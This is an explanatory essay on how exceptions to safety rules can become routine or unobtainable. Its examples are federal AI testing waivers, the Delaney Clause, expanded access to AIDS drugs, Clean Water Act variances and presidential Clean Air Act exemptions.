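# Exceptions to AI safety rules: how to keep waivers from becoming permanent or impossible

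## What is an exception to a safety rule, and how can it fail?

An exception to a safety rule is any decision or clause that frees a party from a rule that would otherwise bind it. Agencies that regulate drugs, aircraft, pollution and oil drilling routinely grant exceptions, and governments and AI developers have begun to write them into AI safety requirements. Nearly every rule needs some exceptions, but a rule can lose its force if they are too easy to get, and it can also fail if nobody can get one.

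A grace period is a kind of exception limited by time, and the US federal government's rules for its own use of AI include one. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, including testing it before use. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The following month Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), began using a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. In its inventory of AI uses, DHS listed both the app's pre-deployment testing and its impact assessment as "in-progress". FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, reported in January 2026 that DHS had listed the app as high-impact and that ICE had not finished the monitoring protocols either. OMB had given agencies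 until April 2026 to bring such systems into line, so the unfinished work did not yet oblige ICE to stop using the app.

An agency that reaches the deadline with a test like this unfinished, and wants to keep the system running, has four options. It can comply by suspending the system until the test is done. It can seek a waiver from its own chief AI officer, who must find in writing that meeting the requirement would raise risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. It can decide that the system is not high-impact, arguing that officials base their decisions mainly on something else. Or it can break the rule and keep using the system.

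A waiver of the testing requirement leaves the other precautions in place, unless the chief AI officer waives those too. A finding that the system is not high-impact removes them all: testing, impact assessment, monitoring, operator training and appeals for people harmed by a decision. An agency that is only late with a test therefore has some reason to prefer this finding to a waiver. Outsiders may struggle to tell which option an agency took. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argued that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

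### Why general rules fit some cases badly

Rules are generalisations, written with typical cases in mind. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of exceptions across US federal law, describes a limit on the power of radio devices, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set to prevent interference. Google had built a motion sensor that exceeded the limit. The FCC judged that the sensor was very unlikely to cause interference and could help people with impaired movement or speech to control a phone by gesture. Enforcing the limit would have denied them that help without protecting anyone, so the FCC granted a waiver.

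Rules also leave out cases that their purpose would cover. For example, the US workplace safety agency tightened its limit on benzene, a carcinogen, for refineries and other petrochemical plants. It left out petrol station attendants, the largest group of exposed workers at about 800,000.

OMB's testing duty could fail in both ways. If an agency's flood-warning model breaks down and the only replacement is untested, waiting for the test may be more dangerous than using the replacement. A waiver on grounds of overall risk suits that case well. The duty could also miss harmful uses of AI, because it applies only where AI output is a principal basis for a decision. OMB acknowledges in the same memorandum that risk can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision. A tool that slightly influences thousands of decisions without being a principal basis for any of them could do considerable harm and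 not be covered.

### Waivers, variances, exemptions and classification

A waiver is an exception that an authority grants on request to a named party or use. The rule still covers the case, but the authority lifts one or more requirements. The FCC's permission to Google was a waiver.

A variance replaces the general requirement with one fitted to the case. For example, a factory that cannot install the standard filter might be allowed to run at lower output instead. A compensating measure is any substitute safeguard that an authority requires as a condition of an exception, whether a waiver or a variance.

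Legislators write a statutory exemption into the law, and it applies to everyone who meets its description, without any request. In 2005, after lobbying by gas producers, the US Congress exempted hydraulic fracturing fluids from the Safe Drinking Water Act. Rules below the level of statute contain similar clauses. OMB, for instance, exempts from its precautions the intelligence agencies and any pilot programmes of limited scale and duration that a chief AI officer has certified.

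The classification step, which decides whether a case falls under the rule at all, comes before any of this. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forbids hospital staff to flush unused medicines down the drain, but only if the medicines count as hazardous waste. Most do not, so hospitals keep flushing them without needing an exception. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes a recent AI example. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter "high-impact" category. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision, so the classification depends on whether a tool that "supports" an evaluation provides such a basis. An agency that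 follows the advice needs no waiver for those tools, so they won't appear in any count of waivers. Moving a case outside the rule at this step is upstream reclassification. It can be correct, but it can also be a way to avoid the waiver procedure.

Legal usage is much looser than these definitions. The Federal Aviation Administration grants "waivers" to drone operators who propose a different method that is just as safe, which makes them variances as defined here. Fisheries regulations allow a single boat an "exemption" from running its tracking device, and pipeline operators apply for "special permits". Coglianese and colleagues sort all of these into carveouts, which are written into a rule and apply to a category, and dispensations, which come later and apply to particular parties. They also count an official's quiet decision not to enforce a rule as a dispensation, so the fourth option,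 breaking the rule, can become an exception if the enforcer knows and does nothing.

### Rot and freeze

Exceptions weaken a rule when they multiply, outlive their reasons or become routine. Anyone with access to the records can see the signs: the same parties keep renewing, the number of exceptions in force rises, and the reviews meant to test them lapse. Investigators of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill found that it "had become routine" for federal officials to grant certain exemptions, mostly from rules on testing the blowout preventer, the device that seals a well when control is lost. The agency in charge had approved exemptions for the well days before the explosion. A single exception can also outlive its reason. In 1973 the EPA exempted ships from a water pollution requirement because, as an official later explained, the agency did not think the area important at the time. Ships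 went on discharging ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades and brought in zebra mussels, which clog municipal pipes.

Many exceptions do not by themselves prove that the exception process is failing, since each may be justified and the rule may be badly written. Sean Croston, in an article that Coglianese and colleagues quote, compares the situation to parents who let their child stay up late most nights. They have in effect set a new bedtime and should announce it.

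The opposite failure is freeze, in which no usable exception exists and the rule stays rigid until people evade it, reinterpret it or repeal it. The signs are an absence of applications, strained readings of the rule's wording to reach a tolerable result, and finally a campaign to abolish the rule. A federal appeals court warned in 1969 that a rule is more likely to be undercut if it makes no allowance for hardship. An absence of applications can also mean that the rule fits its cases, so it is weak evidence of freeze unless strained readings or pressure for repeal also appear.

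One rule can have both problems. If the waiver procedure is so demanding that nobody uses it, and officials reclassify hard cases instead, waivers are impossible to get in practice while the rule still weakens.

### How much of the law is relief

People who complain about regulation usually point to its volume. Researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center measured that volume by counting words that impose obligations ("shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required"). Coglianese and colleagues repeated the count and added five words that relieve people of obligations ("waive", "exclude", "except", "exempt" and "variance"). They searched the main bodies of federal law for every grammatical form of the words on both lists. They then gave two law-trained coders a random sample of 150 of these words, along with the surrounding text, and the coders found that 95 percent had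 the expected meaning.

| Source | Relieving words | Imposing words | Imposing words per relieving word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register, the government's daily journal (2016) | 146,894 | 746,742 | 5.1 |
| Code of Federal Regulations, the rules in force (2017) | 241,225 | 1,429,897 | 5.9 |
| United States Code, the statutes (2019) | 80,566 | 524,647 | 6.5 |

Regulations contain roughly one relieving word for every five or six imposing words. The ratio was also one to six across 1,210 of the most expensive regulations issued between 1982 and 2016, and 84 percent of these contained at least one relieving word. Tax regulations had about one for every three. Between 2005 and 2017, the number of each kind of word in the Code of Federal Regulations grew by a fifth or slightly more, so the ratio hardly changed.

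The word count shows that exceptions are an ordinary part of regulation, but not how much relief anyone receives. A provision allowing an administrator to "waive the provisions of this subpart" counts as one word, whether the administrator never uses it or uses it every week. The codes also don't record the waivers agencies have granted or their decisions to leave a rule unenforced. For these reasons, Coglianese and colleagues regard their ratio as an underestimate. That seems right for waivers, but the method also gives the same weight to an "except" that reduces a paperwork duty as to one that exempts an industry, and "except" makes up about half of the relieving words in the Code of Federal Regulations. A word count also can't separate justified exceptions from bad ones, so the steady balance since 2005 doesn't show whether bad exceptions are widespread.

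The other half of *Unrules* compares the legal checks on imposing an obligation with the weaker checks on waiving one. To impose an obligation, a federal agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and publish the final text. If the rule is costly, the agency must also analyse its costs and benefits for White House review. Agencies grant most waivers through informal decisions, which the general statute for administrative procedure barely regulates. A company can nearly always challenge a new obligation in court, but someone who objects to another party's waiver must first show a concrete personal injury. Since a 1985 Supreme Court ruling, courts have also presumed that they may not review an agency's decision to leave a rule unenforced.

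Publicity is just as lopsided between obligations and exceptions. Coglianese and colleagues sampled 75 statutory and 75 regulatory provisions that authorise exceptions for businesses. Only 15 percent of the statutory provisions and 20 percent of the regulatory ones required any disclosure, and agencies listed the recipients for no more than a fifth. Incentives explain part of this. An agency has reason to publish an obligation because it cannot enforce it otherwise, whereas a waiver works just as well unpublished. The recipient of a waiver also gains a great deal, while the loss is usually spread thinly over people who may never hear of it.

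The imbalance is common but not universal. The FCC posts waiver requests and decisions online, and courts have struck down some exemptions. In *Unrules Can Unravel Business Regulations*, a short companion piece, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters call for more openness and closer oversight. They do not want to abolish exceptions, because administrators sometimes need them to adjust a rule to circumstances.

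### Whether an exception is part of the rule

A more radical view is that exceptions do not really exist. *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers someone who has resolved to eat no cookies and then comes across the best cookies in the state. Making an exception just this once seems sensible but threatens the resolution. The post advises following only rules that have no exceptions. A person who finds a legitimate exception should immediately replace the old rule with one that covers situations of that kind. A person who is unwilling to do so should conclude that the exception was not compelling and keep to the rule. The reasoning is that the actual rule was always the stated rule together with the criteria for a legitimate exception. To avoid clutter, a person should also prefer simple rules, audit them from time to time, and watch for criteria that are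 growing laxer.

By this argument, the federal rule was closer to "test before use, unless the chief AI officer finds that testing would raise overall risk or block critical work" than to "test before use". Anyone who wants to know how strict the rule is has to read the exception as carefully as the requirement. The criteria for exceptions should therefore be in writing, because otherwise nobody outside the deciding office knows what the rule is. The advice to replace the rule, and to refuse any exception that one would not be willing to generalise, is also a decent defence against exceptions gradually weakening the rule.

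It works less well once more than one person is involved. The cookie-eater writes the rule, follows it, judges the hard cases and can amend it in a moment. In government, different people do those jobs, and amending a regulation can take months or years. Meanwhile, somebody must still decide what to do about the flood-warning model. Criteria that look complete also leave room for disagreement. Two chief AI officers could read the same risk assessment and differ on whether testing would raise risk "overall". Their agencies would then follow different rules, because in practice the rule depends partly on who applies it.

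Any provision in the FCC's regulations "may be waived" for good cause, so by the post's reasoning every FCC rule means "comply, unless the Commission finds good cause". A company learns very little from that until it knows how the Commission decides. In 1990 a federal appeals court required such waivers to rest on an appropriate general standard. This helps with cases that resemble earlier ones, but the Commission still has to work out what the standard requires in a case that nobody foresaw.

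## What happens to a safety rule that allows no exceptions?

The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress passed in 1958, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of dose or benefit. It has no equivalent of the FCC's good-cause waiver.

Congressman James Delaney proposed the clause after the FDA allowed small traces of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. He wanted the door to carcinogens "slammed shut and locked", according to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The FDA's parent department thought the clause redundant because the bill already required additives to be safe, but it withdrew its objection after a wording change confirmed that scientists would decide which animal tests were appropriate. Congress passed nearly identical clauses for colour additives in 1960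 and for animal drugs in 1968. Arthur Flemming, the department's secretary, told Congress in 1960 that officials had no basis for using discretion because nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He said the department would ask for that authority if scientists ever found a way to do so.

### How the ban came to reach smaller risks

Richard Merrill, the FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977, wrote in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (1988) that the clause's supporters had assumed that few additives caused cancer and that those few were a serious threat, but both assumptions became harder to defend as laboratories improved.

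Under the law, an additive is almost anything that can reasonably be expected to end up in food, including molecules that migrate from packaging. The number of additives therefore depends partly on what chemists can detect. Until 1955 they usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. Newer methods were more than a thousand times as sensitive. In a survey from the early 1980s, FDA researchers found residues of 60 chemicals in food, 39 of which would probably have been missed in 1955. Animal testing also kept adding to the list of carcinogens. A cosmetics trade association counted four known human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 by 1978, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The ban therefore came to cover more substances at ever lower doses, even though its wording hadn't changed.

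### Ways around the clause

By Merrill's count, the FDA relied on the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food. Companies rarely applied for approval of an additive that they knew caused cancer in animals, perhaps because the ban deterred them. But the FDA also found reasons to conclude that the clause did not apply to particular substances.

| Substance | Year | The FDA's reason for not applying the clause |
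|---|---|---|
| Selenium in animal feed | 1973 | It causes tumours only at doses high enough to damage the liver first |
| Industrial contaminants such as PCBs | 1974 | They serve no purpose in food, so they are not "additives" |
| Lead acetate in hair dye | 1980 | Feeding studies are not "appropriate" tests for a dye used on the scalp |
| A carcinogenic impurity in the dye Green No. 6 | 1982 | The impurity is a "constituent"; the dye itself does not cause cancer |

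Some of these readings were better than others. A federal appeals court accepted the argument about constituents in a 1984 challenge to a related dye. The lead acetate decision was weaker, since the FDA seems to have judged the tests inappropriate mainly because the risk was small. All four readings changed the classifications that determine whether the ban applies, and left its text intact.

In 1977, after a Canadian study found malignant tumours in male rats fed saccharin, the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener from food. It put the cancer risk at roughly one in ten thousand, too high to call trivial. Consumers, manufacturers and doctors who treated diabetic children protested, and within months Congress had blocked the ban for two years. Congress later renewed the block four times, but it left the Delaney Clause, which bans food additives found to cause cancer in animals, in place for everything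 else. Merrill thinks this persuaded some officials that Congress would rescue a popular product but never rewrite the rule, so the officials would have to fix the rule themselves.

In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, though it acknowledged that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA claimed an inherent power to disregard risks below one in a million under the *de minimis* doctrine, by which the law does not concern itself with trifles. Justice Department lawyers were unwilling to defend this claim and pressed the FDA to revise its explanation. The FDA then said that the dyes gave rats cancer but did not "induce cancer" within the meaning of the clause.

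### Two court rulings and an amendment

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected both explanations. It held that the clause for colour additives contains no implied exception for trivial risks. Once the FDA finds that a dye causes cancer in animals, it must refuse approval. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial and ruled "with some reluctance". They also accepted that the ban could make people less safe, because a manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. But a House committee had considered and rejected an exception for minute amounts in 1960, so the judges left any change to Congress.

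*Les v. Reilly* applied the same reasoning to food additives. In 1988 the EPA, which sets limits for pesticides in food, found that four pesticides caused cancer but kept allowing them in certain processed foods because it judged the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit set that decision aside. Under the law at the time, a pesticide could remain in processed food up to the limit for the raw crop, and any higher concentration counted as an additive. The EPA objected that this could ban a pesticide that becomes concentrated in processing while permitting a more dangerous one that does not. The court replied that only Congress could change the scheme.

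The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported EPA officials as saying that at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn. This was a small part of the market. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, from the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns against pesticides, estimated that the clause affected perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses.

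In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, by 417 votes to none in the House. The act set a single standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm" for pesticide residues in raw and processed food, and gave the EPA ten years to reassess every existing limit against it. Growers and chemical suppliers supported the act because it ended the ban. Many environmental groups supported it because it tightened the rules for raw food and added protection for children. The act includes an exception that permits somewhat higher residues where a pesticide prevents a greater health risk or a serious disruption to the food supply. Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* predicted that manufacturers would seldom, if ever, use it.

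*Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) shows that Congress left the Delaney Clause unchanged, although newspapers reported its repeal. Congress instead changed the definition of "food additive" to exclude pesticide residues. The FDA had already been narrowing the clause's reach by interpretation, and Congress did so by open vote. A separate bill would have replaced the remaining bans, mostly with a negligible-risk standard, but it never came to a vote in committee.

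The clause therefore still applies to other food additives, to colours and, with some allowance for livestock, to animal drugs. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its authorisation of the dye Red No. 3 in food and in drugs that people swallow "as a matter of law". It did so even though it said that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, and that the evidence did not support claims of a risk to people. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug manufacturers have until 18 January 2028. The FDA was already investigating a hormonal explanation for the rat tumours at the time of the 1987 case. Red No. 3 was then still on a provisional list that Congress had created in 1960 to last two and a half years.

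### Unapproved drugs for people with AIDS

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it as safe and effective. Before then, people can receive it only under an investigational new drug (IND) exemption, normally as volunteers in a trial. One reason for this caution is that companies went on to seek approval for only about a fifth of the new compounds they tested under INDs in the early 1980s.

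The rule was a poor fit for AIDS, which had no treatment and killed half its victims within a year of diagnosis and nearly all within three. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, reported that by April 1986 only 200 to 300 of the country's 10,000 known AIDS patients had received an experimental drug for the disease in a study.

For years the FDA had let some patients outside trials have experimental drugs, but its regulations did not formally recognise the practice before 1987, so a doctor could not look up the criteria. Patients also found ways around the rule. Buyers' clubs imported unapproved drugs, and some trial participants had their pills analysed to check whether they were placebos. In 1988 the FDA agreed to let people import small quantities for personal use. That October, about a thousand demonstrators surrounded its headquarters to demand faster access.

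By then the FDA had begun to change the formal rule. It had proposed in 1983 to add "treatment use" to its regulations, but according to The Scientist's *FDA Issues Final Rules on Fast Track Drugs* the proposal stalled until demand from people with AIDS revived it. The final rule took effect in June 1987. It allowed doctors to give patients an experimental drug for a serious or life-threatening disease if there was preliminary evidence that it worked, no comparable treatment existed and trials were well under way.

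Some specialists thought this reckless. Charles Moertel, a cancer researcher at the Mayo Clinic, called it "a totally irresponsible regulatory act". Robert Temple, who directed drug review at the FDA, worried that the proposed wording would let unsuitable drugs spread widely. The trials were also at risk, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to accept a one-in-two chance of a placebo.

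In *HIV/AIDS Treatment INDs Allowed to Proceed*, the FDA lists eleven AIDS-related products that it released under the 1987 rule, and it later approved all eleven. That suggests the agency chose carefully, but it may also mean the exception was too narrow to help patients whose only hope was a drug at an earlier stage of testing.

In 1989, Anthony Fauci, who led federal AIDS research, backed a "parallel track" for those patients. Patients who could not join a trial would receive the drug while the trial ran, on less evidence than the treatment-use rule required. Thousands received the antiviral drug ddI this way before the government published the final policy in April 1992.

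Accelerated approval went further, because it changed the test for selling a drug. An interim FDA rule of October 1988 had already provided for approval after the second of the usual three phases of trials. Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Requires Replication of Phase II Findings* (1988) reported that the FDA expected this to cut the time spent on clinical testing by a third to a half. The accelerated approval rule, issued in December 1992, allowed approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a count of immune cells that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company then had to confirm the benefit in further trials, many of which ran late. The FDA had again acted before the rule existed, approving ddI largely on cell counts in 1991.

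### From rigid text to correction

In both histories, people worked around a rigid rule for years before anyone amended it. The workarounds relieved the worst cases, which probably made amendment less urgent. Merrill argues that under the Delaney Clause, the FDA's ingenuity after saccharin averted the crises that might have forced Congress to act. The workarounds also made safety decisions hard for outsiders to see.

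The two rules were corrected in different ways. Courts ended the evasion of the Delaney Clause, which forced Congress to revisit the question of pesticides 23 years after the selenium decision. Changing the rule on drug access took nine years, from the 1983 proposal to accelerated approval, and involved no court. The FDA could amend its own regulations, whereas only Congress could change the clause. The people harmed by the drug rule were also dying, and they had organised and appeared on television. Correction isn't inevitable, and the ban on carcinogenic colours has been fully rigid again since 1987. Sometimes the correction is itself an exception procedure. After the Endangered Species Act halted a nearly finished dam, for example, Congress created a committee to grant exemptions from the Act.

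### The case for absolute rules

Lobbyists have little to gain from pressuring an official who has no discretion. The FDA was under pressure from elsewhere in the government when it approved the two dyes. A congressional committee found that the FDA's staff and commissioner were at first unwilling to rely on the *de minimis* argument, and Merrill judges that the White House budget office played a significant and perhaps decisive part. Because the clause was worded rigidly, a consumer group could defeat the approval in court without disputing any risk estimate. Lobbyists can still go to Congress, as the saccharin industry did, but they have to win a recorded vote there. Turner regards settling who may decide that a cancer risk is acceptable as the clause's neglected purpose.

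A small risk to each person can also add up. If 250 million people each face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from a hazard, that comes to about 250 cancers, and an agency that disregards one such risk can disregard dozens. An absolute rule prevents this accumulation, at least for the hazard it covers.

Absolute rules should also take less work to apply. The D.C. Circuit observed that the FDA's exception for trivial risks made extra work for the agency, which had to estimate the risk after finishing the animal tests. An absolute rule does save that work, but the total saving is smaller than it seems, because scientists must still decide whether a tumour is malignant and whether a study was sound, and the FDA spent years devising theories to avoid the clause.

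The argument from irreversible harm is the most persuasive of these, and it would apply equally to publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model, which nobody can recall. If a mistake is permanent and nobody can estimate its likelihood, refusing every request may be wiser than trusting officials to pick out the safe ones. Flemming made this case for carcinogens in his 1960 testimony, and it was reasonable then. It became weaker for some substances as scientists learned to estimate the risks of low doses. It never suited the AIDS drugs, because patients could die waiting for them, making refusal as irreversible as approval.

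The D.C. Circuit named three circumstances that made the ban on colours understandable: great public concern about cancer, how little people would lose by going without the product, and Congress's ability to correct mistakes. The second best explains why the ban on colours lasted and the ban on saccharin did not. Delaney told Congress that colours had no value beyond "eye appeal". Manufacturers could usually find another dye, and the ban has lasted for more than sixty years. Diabetics had no good substitute for saccharin, and the ban on it collapsed before it took effect. People with AIDS had no alternative at all. An absolute rule therefore seems workable where those it binds can do without what it forbids, and where refusal does not itself cause serious harm.

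The third circumstance was less dependable than the judges assumed. Flemming had promised that the government would ask Congress for discretion once science could support it. By 1987 the court thought that moment "may well have arrived". Congress has since granted that discretion for pesticide residues but not for colours, so the FDA had to withdraw Red No. 3 in 2025 even though it did not believe the dye endangered anyone.

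## What should an applicant have to prove, and who should decide?

The ban on carcinogenic colours allows no exceptions, but most safety rules would cause serious harm if they were that strict. They need someone to judge requests for exceptions and a test to judge them by. Two US pollution laws handle this very differently. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory that wants a looser limit must show the EPA that it differs from the factories the agency studied when it set the limit. Under section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act, the President may exempt a factory from a limit on hazardous air pollution after determining that the technology to meet it is not available and that an exemption would serve national security. Companies have applied for looser limits under the Clean Water Act since the 1970s. No president granted an exemption under section 112(i)(4) until April 2025, but by July 2026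 President Trump had exempted about 200 facilities.

### A variance for plants that do not fit their category

The Clean Water Act of 1972 bases its national limits on what treatment technology can achieve, regardless of the condition of the river receiving the waste. The EPA sorts factories into industrial categories, studies how plants in each category treat their waste and what the treatment costs, then sets a limit for the whole category. It generally based the first round of limits, which companies had to meet by 1977, on the average performance of the best existing plants.

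The EPA had thousands of plants to cover and was bound to miss some differences between them, so it added a variance for plants with "fundamentally different factors". In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Train* (1977), the Supreme Court let the agency set the first-round limits by category only if it made some allowance for variations between individual plants.

Suppose a paper mill on a steep riverbank has no flat land for the large settling ponds that the EPA assumed paper mills would use to clean their waste. To get a variance, the mill must show that it differs fundamentally from the mills the EPA had in mind on a factor the regulations recognise, such as the make-up of its raw waste, the age and layout of its equipment, or the land available. It must also show that, because of this difference, either the cost of removing the pollution would be wholly out of proportion to what the EPA expected,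 or the treatment would do far more harm in other ways, for instance by using much more energy. If the mill proves all this, the regulator writes an alternative limit, which may be looser only as far as the difference justifies. For example, if compact treatment tanks would fit on the site, the mill would have to meet the limit that such tanks can achieve.

Under the regulations, a company cannot justify the variance by citing its inability to pay, a shortage of time to install the equipment, or the river's capacity to absorb the waste. The variance can also make a limit stricter. Anyone with an interest, including a neighbour, may argue that a plant is so unlike the rest of its category that it should meet a stricter limit.

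### Why inability to pay did not count

Crushed-stone and coal companies objected to the first of these exclusions, arguing that the EPA had to consider whether an individual company could afford to comply. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *EPA v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980).

The EPA had already weighed the total cost of each limit against its benefits for the category as a whole. Congress knew that some plants would close, and it provided for a company's economic capability only in a separate clause about the stricter limits due in the 1980s. The Court also noted that a limit based on good current practice costs most for the plants with the worst equipment, so letting those plants plead hardship would excuse the discharges that most needed to be reduced.

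Under this test, cost matters only when it comes from a physical difference. If two mills stand on equally steep ground, they have the same claim to a variance, even if one is profitable and the other is nearly bankrupt. This makes the test easier to apply honestly, because an inspector can check whether a site has room for ponds, whereas a company has a good deal of control over how poor it looks on paper.

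### Correcting a mistake in the category

In 1977 Congress forbade the EPA to "modify" its limits for a list of toxic pollutants. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that this ruled out variances for those pollutants. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. NRDC* (1985).

Justice White's majority opinion distinguished two kinds of relief. Some clauses of the Act let a plant exceed a correctly set limit because the plant was short of money or because the water it discharged into could take more pollution. The majority thought Congress might have meant to prohibit only this first kind. The second kind, a variance for fundamentally different factors, corrects a limit that the EPA set without the relevant facts. If the agency had known about the steep riverbank, it could have put the mill in its own subcategory,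 and a variance reaches the same result later. Justice Marshall, in dissent, thought Congress wanted the EPA to regulate toxic pollutants category by category and meant to stop it from adjusting limits for single plants.

In the majority's view, the variance corrects an error made in classification. Unlike upstream reclassification, it requires a named plant to request the change and present evidence, and the plant must still meet the limit it receives.

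Congress wrote the variance into the statute in 1987 and allowed it for toxic pollutants, but made the test harder to pass. An applicant can no longer cite cost as the fundamental difference. It must rely on information that it gave the EPA while the agency was writing the limit, or that it had no reasonable chance to give. It must apply within 180 days after the limit is issued, and the EPA has 180 days to decide. Meanwhile, the applicant must comply with the national limit.

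Under these conditions, a company gains nothing by withholding awkward facts until the rule is final, and it cannot use a weak application to delay compliance. But they also make the procedure work poorly for surprises. A 180-day window suits an industry whose plants already exist when the regulator sets the limit, though it would suit AI much less well because developers keep finding new uses for a model after its release.

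### The President's power under the Clean Air Act

Under Section 112(i)(4), the President makes the two determinations and can then grant an exemption for up to two years. The President may extend it any number of times, for up to two years each time, and must report each exemption and extension to Congress. The section does not mention an application or require a comparison between the applicant and other plants.

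NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters* says the exemption power went unused for 55 years, counting from the enactment of section 112(i)(4). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which defends the exemptions in court, also dates the section to 1970. The power does date from 1970, but it was originally in section 112(c)(2), and the President had to find that national security required the plant in question to operate. Congress moved the power to section 112(i)(4) when it rewrote section 112 in 1990, and required only that the exemption be in the national security interests of the United States. That test is easier to meet, because an exemption can serve national security even if the country could manage without the plant.

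The exemption's disuse before 1990 is also weaker evidence than its disuse afterward. Between 1970 and 1990 the EPA regulated only seven hazardous air pollutants under section 112, so few companies had a standard to be exempted from. After 1990 it issued standards for scores of industries. The advocates' case is therefore stronger if it rests on the later period, when five presidents in a row, including Trump in his first term, had the present wording and many occasions to use it, but none did.

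### Exemptions by email

In March 2025 the EPA invited companies to email requests for presidential exemptions from nine sets of air pollution rules, most of which the Biden administration had tightened the year before. Companies had until the end of the month to apply. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained at least 3,000 pages of the correspondence through public records requests and reported on it in May 2026.

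One request came from the owner of a Pennsylvania power plant that burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin. The company wrote that keeping its compliance costs low mattered "for the security of the United States", and a presidential proclamation approved the exemption 11 days later. A businessman wrote, "Hello, I am a gas company looking for an exemption. How do I start?" Two trade groups asked for a blanket exemption for about 640 member companies, but the administration decided that each company had to apply for itself.

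In May 2026, ProPublica counted more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico that Trump had exempted. More than 70 of them had faced formal EPA enforcement in the previous five years. Few requests appear to have failed, although the administration had published no decisions for three of the nine groups: makers of rubber tyres, iron and steel, and lime.

*Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, an August 2026 Just Security article by an NRDC lawyer who is suing over the exemptions, breaks them down by industry. *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump*, a case summary by French and Coombe (2026), gives the number of sterilisation plants, and a complaint from Earthjustice (2025), an environmental law group, gives the number of coke plants.

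| Industry | First exemptions | Exempted by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power | April 2025 | 71 plants, about a third of the industry |
| Chemical manufacturing | July 2025 | 70 plants, out of somewhat more than 200 under the rule |
| Commercial sterilisation | July 2025 | 40 plants, nearly 45 percent of the industry |
| Taconite (iron ore) processing | July 2025 | The whole industry |
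| Copper smelting | October 2025 | One of two operating smelters |
| Coke ovens | November 2025 | All 11 plants under the rule |

Twenty of the 70 chemical plants received their exemptions in July 2026, only days before such plants had to start complying with parts of the rule, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026). The EPA had estimated that the rule would cut the cancer risk from toxic air near these plants by 96 percent. In the latest count, a New York Times investigation titled *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (October 2026), Lipton and Joselow found 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, with about 3.3 million people living within three miles of at least one of them.

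The EPA told ProPublica that it "played no role" in the determinations and only forwarded the emails to the White House. But internal messages reported in *EPA rushed to erect pollution pass program* (Reilly, 2025) show that EPA staff solicited applications and that a senior political appointee was in direct contact with at least one applicant. Both accounts can be true if the agency helped to run the programme but its scientists and engineers had no say in who qualified, which is roughly how an EPA employee described it to ProPublica. The agency therefore recruited applicants without checking their claims.

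This led to apparent mistakes in the proclamations. One appears to place a Louisiana plant in Alabama, and another entry is for an Alabama plant that may not exist. NRDC points out that the proclamation on sterile medical equipment exempted a plant that sterilises spices and nuts.

### Was the technology unavailable?

The record contradicts, for at least some of the plants, the White House's claim that the 2024 rules demanded technologies that "don't exist outside the imagination of Biden's EPA bureaucrats". NRDC cites EPA evidence that most of the exempted coal plants had already installed the equipment, and several utilities had said publicly that they were installing the controls. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke plants would not face significant immediate difficulty in complying, but six weeks later Trump determined that the technology for coke plants was not available. Some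 of the duties he lifted, such as checking regularly for leaks, hardly depend on new technology.

The proclamations define availability more loosely than the word suggests. The one for coke ovens, which Earthjustice quotes, says that the technology does not exist "in a commercially viable form sufficient to allow implementation" by the deadlines. Equipment that exists could fail this test because it is expensive or would arrive late. The Supreme Court did not let companies use inability to pay as an excuse under the Clean Water Act, but here cost can be a reason to call technology "unavailable". Freeport-McMoRan, which owns the exempted copper smelter, argued that compliance would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and reduce emissions very little. That may be a good argument for changing the rule, but it does not show that the equipment doesn't exist.

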